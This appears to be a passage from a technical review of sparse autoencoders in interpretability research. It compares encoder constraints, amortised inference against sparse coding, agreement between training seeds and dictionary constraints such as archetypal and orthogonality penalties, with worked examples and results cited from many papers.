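Some latents die for a reason that has nothing to do with how the encoder and decoder relate. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a network that predicts protein structures, with the same SAE design. They trace the difference to the mean activation μ. A latent's reading before any bias is

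w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, no input can make the reading positive, and the latent is dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly chosen encoder vectors and 100,000 inputs, they estimate that a ReLU keeps a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of latents permanently at zero, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 1 in 100,000 at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the γ of AlphaFold3. The share can be far higher in a TopK SAE, because TopK selects the same few latents on every input, those whose encoder vectors point most nearly along μ.

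Across 454 network-layer combinations, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with initial latent deaths caused by ReLU and 0.89 with those caused by TopK. Subtracting the mean before training cut the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Even with AuxK, at least 75% of latents remained dead in the worst cases.

Neither tying nor alignment prevents a large mean activation from keeping a latent dead. If the mean is (−10, 0) and the activations vary around it by about 1, a latent with w = d = (1, 0) and no bias never fires, although its alignment score is 1. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training only on language models. We don't know whether aligned training would help on a network like AlphaFold3, and subtracting the mean is the obvious first step.

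### Agreement between seeds and removal of a false cue

To measure agreement between seeds, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs, found the nearest decoder vector in the second SAE for each one in the first, and averaged the cosines. Aligned TopK SAEs on Gemma agreed more than standard ones, and the difference appeared early in training. But their definition of this average does not exclude dead latents, whose decoder vectors stay near their random starting directions. If the average includes dead latents, having fewer of them would raise it even if the live latents agreed no better.

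In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train SAEs in parallel with a penalty that directly encourages them to learn similar features. This requires at least two SAEs, while aligned training needs only one.

Spurious-correlation removal tests whether a dictionary separates two attributes. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from data in which profession and gender are correlated. The researcher then deletes the latents that carry gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. With 65,000 latents, aligned SAEs did better than standard SAEs on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, above which aligned SAEs did better by a growing margin.

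Brzozowski and Chung take this to mean that alignment helps more as the SAE has to be more selective about which latents it activates. The result suggests the opposite, because a higher L0 means more latents are active. The exception also covers a range that matters in practice, since sparse codes are easier to read and many researchers train SAEs with well under 110 active latents.

### Comparison with tied weights

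Brzozowski and Chung also trained tied SAEs with 16,384 latents on both networks. Compared with standard training, tying reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction, while aligned training reduced dead latents and improved reconstruction.

| | Free | Aligned | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | Any vector | Any vector whose dot product with the decoder vector is 1 | The decoder vector |
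| Can subtract a neighbour's leakage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can turn a parent latent off when its child is present | Yes | Yes | Only if latents compete |
| Dead latents | Most | Almost none | Fewer than free |
| Reconstruction | Middle | Best | Worst |

The first three rows follow from the algebra and the last two from these experiments. The tied SAEs had about half as many parameters, so wider ones might close some of the gap in reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung did not compare the interpretability or absorption rates of tied and aligned latents. The result is therefore good evidence that tying reduces reconstruction accuracy, but it doesn't show which method finds truer features.

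### What a score of one leaves open

Brzozowski and Chung justify the constraint with a proof for one latent and one activation, without a bias or penalty. If the reconstruction is exact, x = (w·x)d, so x is a multiple αd of the decoder vector d. Substituting gives α = α(w·d), so w·d = 1.

A bias changes the alignment score needed for exact reconstruction. With a bias b, reconstructing a feature of strength α exactly requires α = α(w·d) + b, where w·d is the alignment score. If the feature always has strength 1 and b = −0.5, the score must be 1.5. If the strength varies, b must be 0 and the score must be 1. Fixing the score at 1 therefore works for features of varying strength, but it can make a latent whose negative bias provides a useful threshold underestimate its feature.

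When several latents are active, a good encoder must also meet a condition that the score doesn't measure. Suppose that a set of latents, again without biases, reconstructs every combination of its decoder vectors exactly, and that none of these vectors is a combination of the others. Then each encoder vector must have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with each of the others. Aligned training enforces the first condition but relies on the training loss for the second. For example, the tied vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have a score of 1, but their dot product with each other is 0.8, so each latent also picks up 80% of the other's feature.

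If the decoder vectors depend on one another, even the first condition can fail. Suppose two identical latents have d = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0), so each reads and writes half of a feature. Together they reconstruct the feature exactly, but each has a score of 0.5. If their scores were 1, they would write the feature twice. Aligned training may therefore discourage exact duplicates, which would be a benefit, although it does not appear in the proof.

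Aligned training is less effective against duplicate latents that fire on different inputs. In a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, Zhang and Wang describe two latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74 but whose encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.21. Tying would rule this pair out, but aligned training allows it because the encoder vectors can still differ in their components perpendicular to the decoder vectors.

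Absorption also gets through, because both latents of the absorbing pair in the previous section already have an alignment score of 1.

### Penalties on the weights

A penalty can pull the encoder towards the decoder without fixing anything exactly. The squared difference between the vectors is

‖w − d‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 w·d

If the decoder vector d has length one and the encoder vector w satisfies w·d = 1, then ‖w − d‖² equals ‖w‖² − 1, so penalising the difference and penalising the encoder's length have the same effect. For example, either penalty is 16/9 higher for the encoder vector (1, −4/3) than for the tied vector (1, 0). An encoder vector would then keep a part perpendicular to d only if that part reduced interference enough to offset the added penalty. Both penalties would also remove parts of the encoder vector along directions in which the activations never vary.

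A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so the penalty alone determines how its encoder vector changes. A penalty on size shrinks the vector to zero, while a penalty on the difference between encoder and decoder makes the latent tied again.

Jedryszek and Crook tested a penalty on squared weights in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, first with small SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They called a latent shared if one-to-one matching between seeds paired it with the same latent whether the matching used encoder or decoder vectors, and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. With tied initialisation and unit-length decoder vectors, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from 1.7% to 22.5%. Without tied initialisation, it raised the fraction only from zero to 2.9%.

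A looser measure requires only that matched latents have similar decoder vectors. On this measure, switching to tied initialisation and unit-length decoder vectors raised the fraction of matched latents from 4% to 48%, and adding the penalty then lowered it to 43%.

They next trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M, keeping tied initialisation and the unit-length decoder, so the penalty acted only on the encoder. The shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds. But the penalty also shrank about 90% of the latents to nothing, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did. At k = 40, 1,699 latents remained live, and 35% of these is about 600 shared latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty.

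The steering test added each latent's decoder vector, multiplied by 5, to the network's activations while it generated text. A language model then judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, counting only latents with a valid description. All 300 sampled latents had valid descriptions without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the other 115 were counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance. Among latents with descriptions, average interpretability scores hardly changed.

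Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. If they are right, some of the better agreement between seeds may come from mixed features, because narrow dictionaries mix correlated features and two seeds can learn the same mixture. Their language-model results also come from a single small network, and the penalty's effect on the weights depends on the type of SAE. In TopK SAEs it produced a cluster of latents with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors, but in BatchTopK SAEs it generally moved the two further apart.

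## Limits on how the encoder computes

Tying weights restricts the encoder's vectors, but an SAE also restricts the calculation that uses them. Even when its weights are unconstrained, the encoder takes one dot product per latent, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinearity. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best code for each activation separately. Comparing the two methods shows what is lost by computing the code in a single step.

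### Sparse coding and amortised inference

Sparse coding takes the dictionary as given. Leaving out the decoder bias, the best code for an activation x is the nonnegative z that minimises the usual SAE loss:

‖x − W_dec z‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Another version allows at most k nonzero entries and minimises only the error. Trying every set of 20 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would take nearly 10⁶⁶ attempts, so practical methods improve a code step by step. If the dictionary is also unknown, they alternate between finding codes and adjusting the dictionary.

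One such method, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), starts from z = 0 and repeats an update. For one choice of step size, the update is

z ← ReLU(z + W_decᵀ(x − W_dec z) − λ/2)

Here x − W_dec z is the part of the activation that the current code z leaves unexplained. Since z starts at zero, the first round gives ReLU(W_decᵀx − λ/2), which is the code of a tied SAE with a bias of −λ/2. Such an SAE omits the later rounds of the search, which remove leakage between overlapping features.

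An SAE uses one trained encoder for every activation. This approach, called amortised inference, takes a lot of compute in training but very little for each code afterwards. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained encoder processes about 1.8 million tokens per second, roughly 140 times the 13,000 that an iterative search processes on the same type of GPU.

The amortisation gap is the loss of the encoder's code minus the loss of the best code for the same dictionary. The section on tying used the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). For these directions, with λ = 0.1 and the activation (1, 0), a tied encoder without a bias returns the code (1, 0.8), whose loss is 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. The best code is (0.95, 0), with a loss of about 0.10, so the gap is 0.72. A gap of zero would mean that the encoder finds the best code for its dictionary, but the dictionary could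 still be wrong.

### Matching pursuit step by step

Matching pursuit is a greedy search. At each step, it takes the dot product of the unexplained remainder with every decoder vector and picks the vector whose dot product has the largest absolute value. It adds that dot product to the corresponding latent's entry in the code and subtracts the latent's new contribution from the remainder.

Suppose the activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.8, 0.6), so the correct code is (2, 1).

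| Step | Remainder | Dot product with d₁ | Dot product with d₂ | Code after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 2.6 | (2.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 | (2.8, 0.36) |
| 3 | (−0.29, 0.38) | −0.29 | 0 | (2.51, 0.36) |
| 4 | (0, 0.38) | 0 | 0.23 | (2.51, 0.59) |

The code approaches (2, 1) gradually because each step makes the remainder orthogonal only to the vector just used. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates the strengths of all chosen latents after every choice and reaches (2, 1) in two steps.

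A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 computes both coefficients from the original activation, so it counts the overlap between the directions twice and returns (2.8, 2.6). On the activation (1, 0), matching pursuit picks d₁, which leaves a residual of zero, so it stops with the correct code.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds matching pursuit into an SAE called MP-SAE, whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. According to that paper, matching pursuit can find the right latents even when some decoder vectors are very similar, as long as the similarities are confined to small groups. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies MP-SAE to hierarchies of concepts. It reports that the remainder of the input is often nearly orthogonal to all the vectors chosen so far, although the algorithm guarantees orthogonality only to the latest one.

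### What a single layer cannot compute

In the example above, an untied encoder could also have found the correct code, because two features in a plane can have encoder vectors that avoid interference. With more features than dimensions, no choice of weights can prevent all interference.

In one example, three feature directions lie in the plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). At most two features are present at once, with positive strengths. Every activation then lies in one of the three sectors between neighbouring directions, so it has only one correct code, which a search can find.

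A single-layer encoder cannot always return this code. To read feature 1 correctly whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is present, its first encoder vector would have to be orthogonal to both d₂ and d₃, but no nonzero vector in the plane is. A bias cannot fix this if the strengths vary.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single-layer ReLU encoder must have a nonzero amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be present at once. This holds even when a search could recover every code. The argument extends to TopK and JumpReLU, because the value of an active latent is still a linear reading of the input.

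An encoder with one hidden layer solves the three-direction example. It multiplies each dot product dᵢ·x by 2/3, then subtracts the smallest of the three results from all of them. For d₁ + d₂, the results are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67, and subtracting −0.67 from each gives the correct code, (1, 1, 0). A hidden layer of ReLUs can find the smallest result because it can compare them.

The theorem shows that a single layer must get some codes wrong, but not how many. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier proofs that single-layer encoders succeed assume that the codes are random and that the weights start close to the true dictionary. Cui and colleagues find in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. This fits the example, where errors arise only when two features occur together.

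### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU as constraints

The nonlinearity determines which codes an encoder can return. Hindupur and colleagues describe ReLU and TopK as projections, meaning that each returns the permitted code closest to the encoder's readings. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with an on-off switch for each latent, and the switch is also a projection. The table shows what all three return for two sets of readings, with k = 2 for TopK and a threshold of 1 for JumpReLU.

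| Nonlinearity | Permitted codes | Readings (2, 0.6, 0.5, −1) | Readings (3, 2, 1.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative entries | (2, 0.6, 0.5, 0) | (3, 2, 1.5, 0) |
| TopK | No negative entries, at most two nonzero | (2, 0.6, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | Every entry zero or above 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 1.5, 0) |

TopK keeps a reading of 0.6 in the first case and discards a reading of 1.5 in the second, while JumpReLU does the opposite. Unlike sparse coding, none of the three checks whether the code it returns reconstructs the activation.

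Each rule suits only some concepts, because ReLU and JumpReLU need a flat boundary and TopK uses the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested TopK's limitation on five artificial clusters of points in 128 dimensions, each standing for a concept. The clusters had similar total variance but occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster was far too large for the 6-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them. At their denser settings, though, some of their latents fired together across different clusters.

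In a companion test in two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that no line could separate. Hindupur and colleagues then built an encoder, SpaDE, that measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned points, and it scored 1.0 on both clusters. But SpaDE's code always sums to one, so it cannot double when a feature becomes twice as strong. All these tests used concepts that never occur together, which leaves out the main difficulty of superposition.

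A standard encoder also reads one position at a time. In an image model, each position is a patch of the image, and neighbouring patches often show the same object. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes latents that fire on an object but miss some of the patches inside it. The paper's encoder also uses the neighbouring patches, and its training loss rewards agreement between neighbours in part of the code. This encoder recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On the image model DINOv2, its latents matched concepts better, but its reconstructions were worse.

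### Tests of stronger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by matching its learned features to the true ones and averaging the correlations. When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) scored about 0.1 higher than a single-layer one. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the difference was slightly larger. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the others. The MLP and sparse coding also learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's, so a weak encoder can worsen the directions as well as the codes.

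They then trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. The third, the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), is an iterative search that ran for 100 steps on each batch. They used GPT-4o to compute automated interpretability F1 scores for 500 latents from each method.

| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
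| One hidden layer (MLP) | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative search (LCA) | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP result is strong evidence that an encoder doesn't have to be simple to give readable latents. It is less clear why the MLP did better. Its encoder has about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million for the single layer, and O'Neill and colleagues say the difference in scores needs further investigation. The LCA had a much sparser code but was no more interpretable than the SAE, which the researchers attribute to poor tuning. The LCA's L0 also depends on ignoring values below 0.00001. The comparison predates most work on TopK and JumpReLU, and the researchers left those designs to future research.

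### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

If the encoder were the main problem, replacing it with a search while keeping the SAE's dictionary should help. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tried this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), using FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, on synthetic data. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on others. They used a simple classifier to predict from the code whether one feature was above half strength.

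With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did not meaningfully improve on the SAE's own encoder, because many decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions. Learning the dictionary by sparse coding worked well for up to about 500 features but failed at 5,000. The paper therefore concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

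The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* in the conference proceedings makes the opposite claim. It attributes the failures to amortisation and states that a search substantially improves accuracy on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. The detailed comparison in the full text supports the first account, but the disagreement weakens the evidence.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit raised recovered loss most for the smallest dictionaries, which allow only seven nonzero entries in each decoder vector. For these dictionaries, the increase was 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

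This is consistent with the finding that the dictionary is the bottleneck, because a better search can improve reconstruction with almost any dictionary, including one whose directions are wrong. Accurate codes for the true features also require the right directions.

On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could measure only how useful the codes were. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on codes from sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. Sparse coding is evidently practical with 16,384 latents, but it was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than using the raw activations.

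### Absorption, splitting, dead latents and dense latents

In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute four failures to amortised inference: absorption, dead latents, feature splitting (where several latents share one concept) and dense latents (which fire on a large share of inputs). They argue that a shared encoder has to be a compromise across all inputs, so it handles rare or complicated concepts badly.

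The numbers below are second-hand, from a summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* on the website Paper Notes. Sun and colleagues first tracked the failures through training. Stronger sparsity penalties generally increased reconstruction error and the number of dead latents, without always removing dense ones. In standard SAEs, splitting and absorption rose sharply at high sparsity. One such SAE ended with 35% of its latents dead and an absorption rate of 0.92. TopK reduced the number of dense latents, but its absorption and splitting still tended to rise with sparsity. Gated SAEs had few dead latents but very many dense ones.

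Two further versions change the inference method. The semi-amortised version starts from the encoder's code and improves it with a few ISTA steps, using the same decoder. The non-amortised version searches for a code from scratch. A third design, LocA-SAE, avoids the search by sorting latents into eight groups according to how varied the activations that trigger them are. Each group has its own encoder and limit on active latents. In the table, "splitting" is the gain in F1 from using two latents instead of one to identify a concept.

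| SAE and network | Inference | Normalised error | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder only | 1.499 | 31% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder and ISTA | 0.087 | 2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| LocA-SAE, Pythia | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder only | 0.341 | 10% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder and ISTA | 0.236 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

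Every measure improved, but the first baseline, the TopK SAE on Pythia, is very weak. Returning the mean activation for every input would give a normalised error of 1 or less, so this SAE reconstructed worse than a constant. LocA-SAE's advantage over it may therefore be weak evidence of an advantage over well-trained SAEs. If each group's encoder covers only that group's latents, the separate limits are the real change and the separate encoders add nothing, because an ordinary encoder already has a separate vector for every latent.

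Better inference alone can't easily explain the drop in absorption from 0.923 to zero. In the absorbing pair from earlier, the decoder vectors are p (the parent) and (p + c)/√2 (parent and child together). The only exact code for p + c uses the second latent alone, so the absorption comes from the dictionary, and even a perfect search leaves the parent's latent inactive. Paper Notes' figures for a BatchTopK SAE are consistent with this. Going from 5 to 50 ISTA steps cut the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption barely changed, from 0.110 to 0.121.

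A search can more plausibly reduce the number of dead latents. It works from the decoder vectors, so it can use a latent that the encoder never activates, though a direction that has barely been trained may not mean anything. Reducing the number of dense latents is not clearly an improvement. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them reflect meaningful representations in the network.

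### Can an encoder be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods of dictionary learning before choosing the SAE. They wanted a method that could train on billions of activations, and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and the network is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the network's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at extracting features.

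Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a network with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. They calculate that a nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while linear readings need about 20,000. An activation with 4,096 entries could therefore hold concepts that a search can recover but dot products would miss. They take this as a reason to use a search. Bricken and colleagues' argument supports the opposite conclusion, because the next layer also begins with dot products, so concepts that dot products cannot recover may not affect what the network does.

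O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single layer is too restrictive a standard, since many attention and MLP layers produce the activations. Later layers can also do together what one layer cannot. This is a fair objection to matching the encoder to exactly one layer, but it does not justify an unlimited encoder, which could compute a concept that the network never computes.

A high interpretability score also does not show that the network uses a latent, because a powerful encoder could score well by detecting a property of the text that is present in the activations but that the network ignores. The gains in recovered loss from matching pursuit are more relevant, because they show that the trained encoder was losing information that later layers use. However, recovered loss cannot show that any particular latent is real.

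A weak encoder does not guarantee faithfulness. In the spelling experiment, the "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", even though a single dot product could detect the first letter and the network used that information. The latent missed the word because of the pressure for sparsity, not because the encoder was too weak. To test directly whether an encoder can be too strong, researchers would need to edit features that only a stronger encoder reports and check whether the network's output changes as the features' descriptions predict.

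## Limits on the dictionary of directions

A better encoder cannot correct a dictionary whose vectors point in the wrong directions, so some researchers constrain the decoder vectors directly. They usually do this because SAEs trained on the same activations learn different dictionaries when only the random seed changes.

### Disagreement between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Every SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They matched latents one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

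Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

A latent without a match may still correspond to a real feature. If a network had 100,000 features and two SAEs each correctly found a random 30,000 of them, only 30% of their latents would match. But this kind of chance can't explain the whole result. If each new seed had an independent 42% chance of matching a given latent, only about 1% of latents would remain unmatched after comparison with eight other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% did. Some latents evidently recur across many runs, while others appear in only one. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

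One-to-one matching can also understate agreement. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for a feature, and another has three latents with the same decoder vector, each active on a third of the cases. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that the three latents' contributions add up to the single latent's, yet only one of the three can be matched.

The 0.7 threshold can also lead to the opposite error, counting latents as shared when they behave differently. One SAE might separate the parent p and child c from the section on absorption, while another absorbs the parent. The decoder vectors of the matched latents have cosines of 1 and 0.71, and the encoder vectors have cosines of 0.71 and 1. Both latents count as shared, although the absorbing SAE's parent latent does not activate when the child is present.

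### Directions built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more stable by tying them to the data. Each decoder vector has to be a weighted average of activations:

D = WA

Each row of A is an activation, and each row of D is a decoder vector, which is a weighted average of the activations. The weights are in the corresponding row of W, and they are nonnegative and add up to one. For example, if the activations are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the decoder vector is (0.85, 0.45). The possible averages form the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every activation.

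A separate weight for each of several hundred million activations would be impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A by a matrix C of 32,000 cluster centres, which they find with k-means, a method that sorts the activations into groups and averages each group. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a short distance δ out of the hull:

D = WC + Λ, with ‖Λᵢ‖ ≤ δ for each decoder vector

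Requiring each decoder vector to be a weighted average of activations is meant to rule out directions unrelated to the data, because an edit along such a direction may not activate any mechanism in the network. The constraint can also rule out a real feature. Suppose the only activations are p, where a parent feature is active alone, and p + c, where its child is active too. Every weighted average then has the form p + tc, with t between 0 and 1. If p and c are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine of this average with c is at most 0.71, so no decoder vector can represent the child alone.

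Subtracting the mean activation first removes this problem. The origin then lies inside the hull, so a short enough vector fits in the hull if it points in a direction in which the data vary. The constraint then limits the length of the decoder vectors but no longer their direction.

On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, matched decoder vectors from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927 for relaxed archetypal SAEs and 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

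Fel and colleagues also ran two tests relevant to whether the directions are true. In one, they compared the dictionary's directions with those an image classifier uses to recognise each class. For the network ConvNeXt, with 32,000 latents, the average score of the best-aligned decoder vector rose from 0.17 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect alignment.

The other test measured whether a single latent could detect each object in collages of four objects. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 81% with ordinary SAEs to 94%. Some of the collage sets drew on as many as 20 objects. With 20 objects, a latent that never fires would be right 80% of the time, so the ordinary SAEs may have learned very little.

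### A shared starting point

The archetypal SAE begins training with W equal to the identity matrix, so each decoder vector starts at a cluster centre. Because the centres are the same for every seed, two runs start with identical dictionaries but different encoders.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the runs agree because they share this starting point, not because of the constraint. They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start apart converge. Only stabilisation suggests that the data determine the dictionary.

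To tell the two explanations apart, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres and left it unconstrained. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity of matched decoder vectors, so a lower distance means more agreement.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
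| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

The shared start without the constraint gave the closest agreement on both networks, and the archetypal SAE had the worst reconstruction. The distances also have different meanings, because SAEs with a shared start begin at zero distance from each other and drift apart, while those with random starts begin far apart and move together. On Pythia, a distance of 0.200 from random starts is therefore arguably better evidence of a common solution than 0.170 from a shared start.

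Brzozowski and Chung then trained both designs on Pythia from random starts and tracked the average distance from each decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens, this distance had fallen to about 0.17 for the ordinary SAEs and about 0.35 for the archetypal ones. The constraint seems to have slowed convergence. The random start may also have put archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage, because averaging thousands of centres with random weights gives vectors close to their mean.

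Brzozowski and Chung also object to measuring agreement by cosine when the activations have a large mean. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, but adding a mean of (10, 0, 0) to both gives them a cosine of 0.99. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia before centring, and close to zero on both afterwards. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. An average of 0.30 is probably too small to explain a rise from 0.542 to 0.927, so the shared start is the more serious objection.

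The critique also has limits. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, the language experiment used one layer of one small model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search over settings. They also have a competing remedy, *Aligned Training*, which improves agreement between seeds by constraining the encoder. They make no claim about the archetypal constraint's other benefits, and the classifier and collage results still stand. But Fel and colleagues did not compare against ordinary SAEs started from cluster centres, so the starting point might explain some of those gains too.

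According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection was initialised from the same random seed, which may have inflated the reported agreement between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

Two laboratories may find it easier to compare their latents if they start from the same cluster centres. But agreement that comes from the procedure is not evidence about the network. In the extreme case, two laboratories could draw a random dictionary from the same seed and never train it. Their directions would agree perfectly, but there would be no reason to think that any of them was a feature.

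### Penalties on overlap

Another constraint pushes the dictionary's vectors toward orthogonality. Mencattini and colleagues list near-orthogonality among the formal conditions of the linear representation hypothesis, the view that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites an argument that an SAE may miss the true features unless its directions are nearly orthogonal, because a dense vector has infinitely many decompositions.

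*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains TopK SAEs with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder vectors. For vectors of length one, this amounts to adding

μ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all pairs of latents

where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty can prevent absorption, because absorption makes decoder vectors overlap. The absorbing pair p and (p + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71, which adds μ/2 to the loss, while the separate pair p and c adds nothing. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, absorption reduces the loss by 0.59λ each time the child occurs. If the child occurs in a share q of activations, the separate pair has the lower loss once μ is greater than about 1.17λq. A small μ is therefore enough to prevent absorption when the child is rare.

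*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that, without such a penalty, a parent and child are unstable as separate directions at any angle between them. Absorption makes the pair stable because the two latents no longer fire together.

However, orthogonality does not guarantee the right pair, because the wrong pair that tied weights allow, (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, is also orthogonal.

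The penalty also distorts features whose directions really do overlap. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6), next to a fixed decoder vector (1, 0), and always occurs alone at strength 1. Turning its decoder vector away from its neighbour lowers the overlap penalty but increases the reconstruction error. Making the two vectors orthogonal would take a turn of 53 degrees. Ignoring sparsity, the loss is lowest at these angles:

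| Share of activations with the feature | Turn away from the true direction |
|---|---|
| 10μ | 3 degrees |
| μ | 27 degrees |
| μ/10 | 50 degrees |

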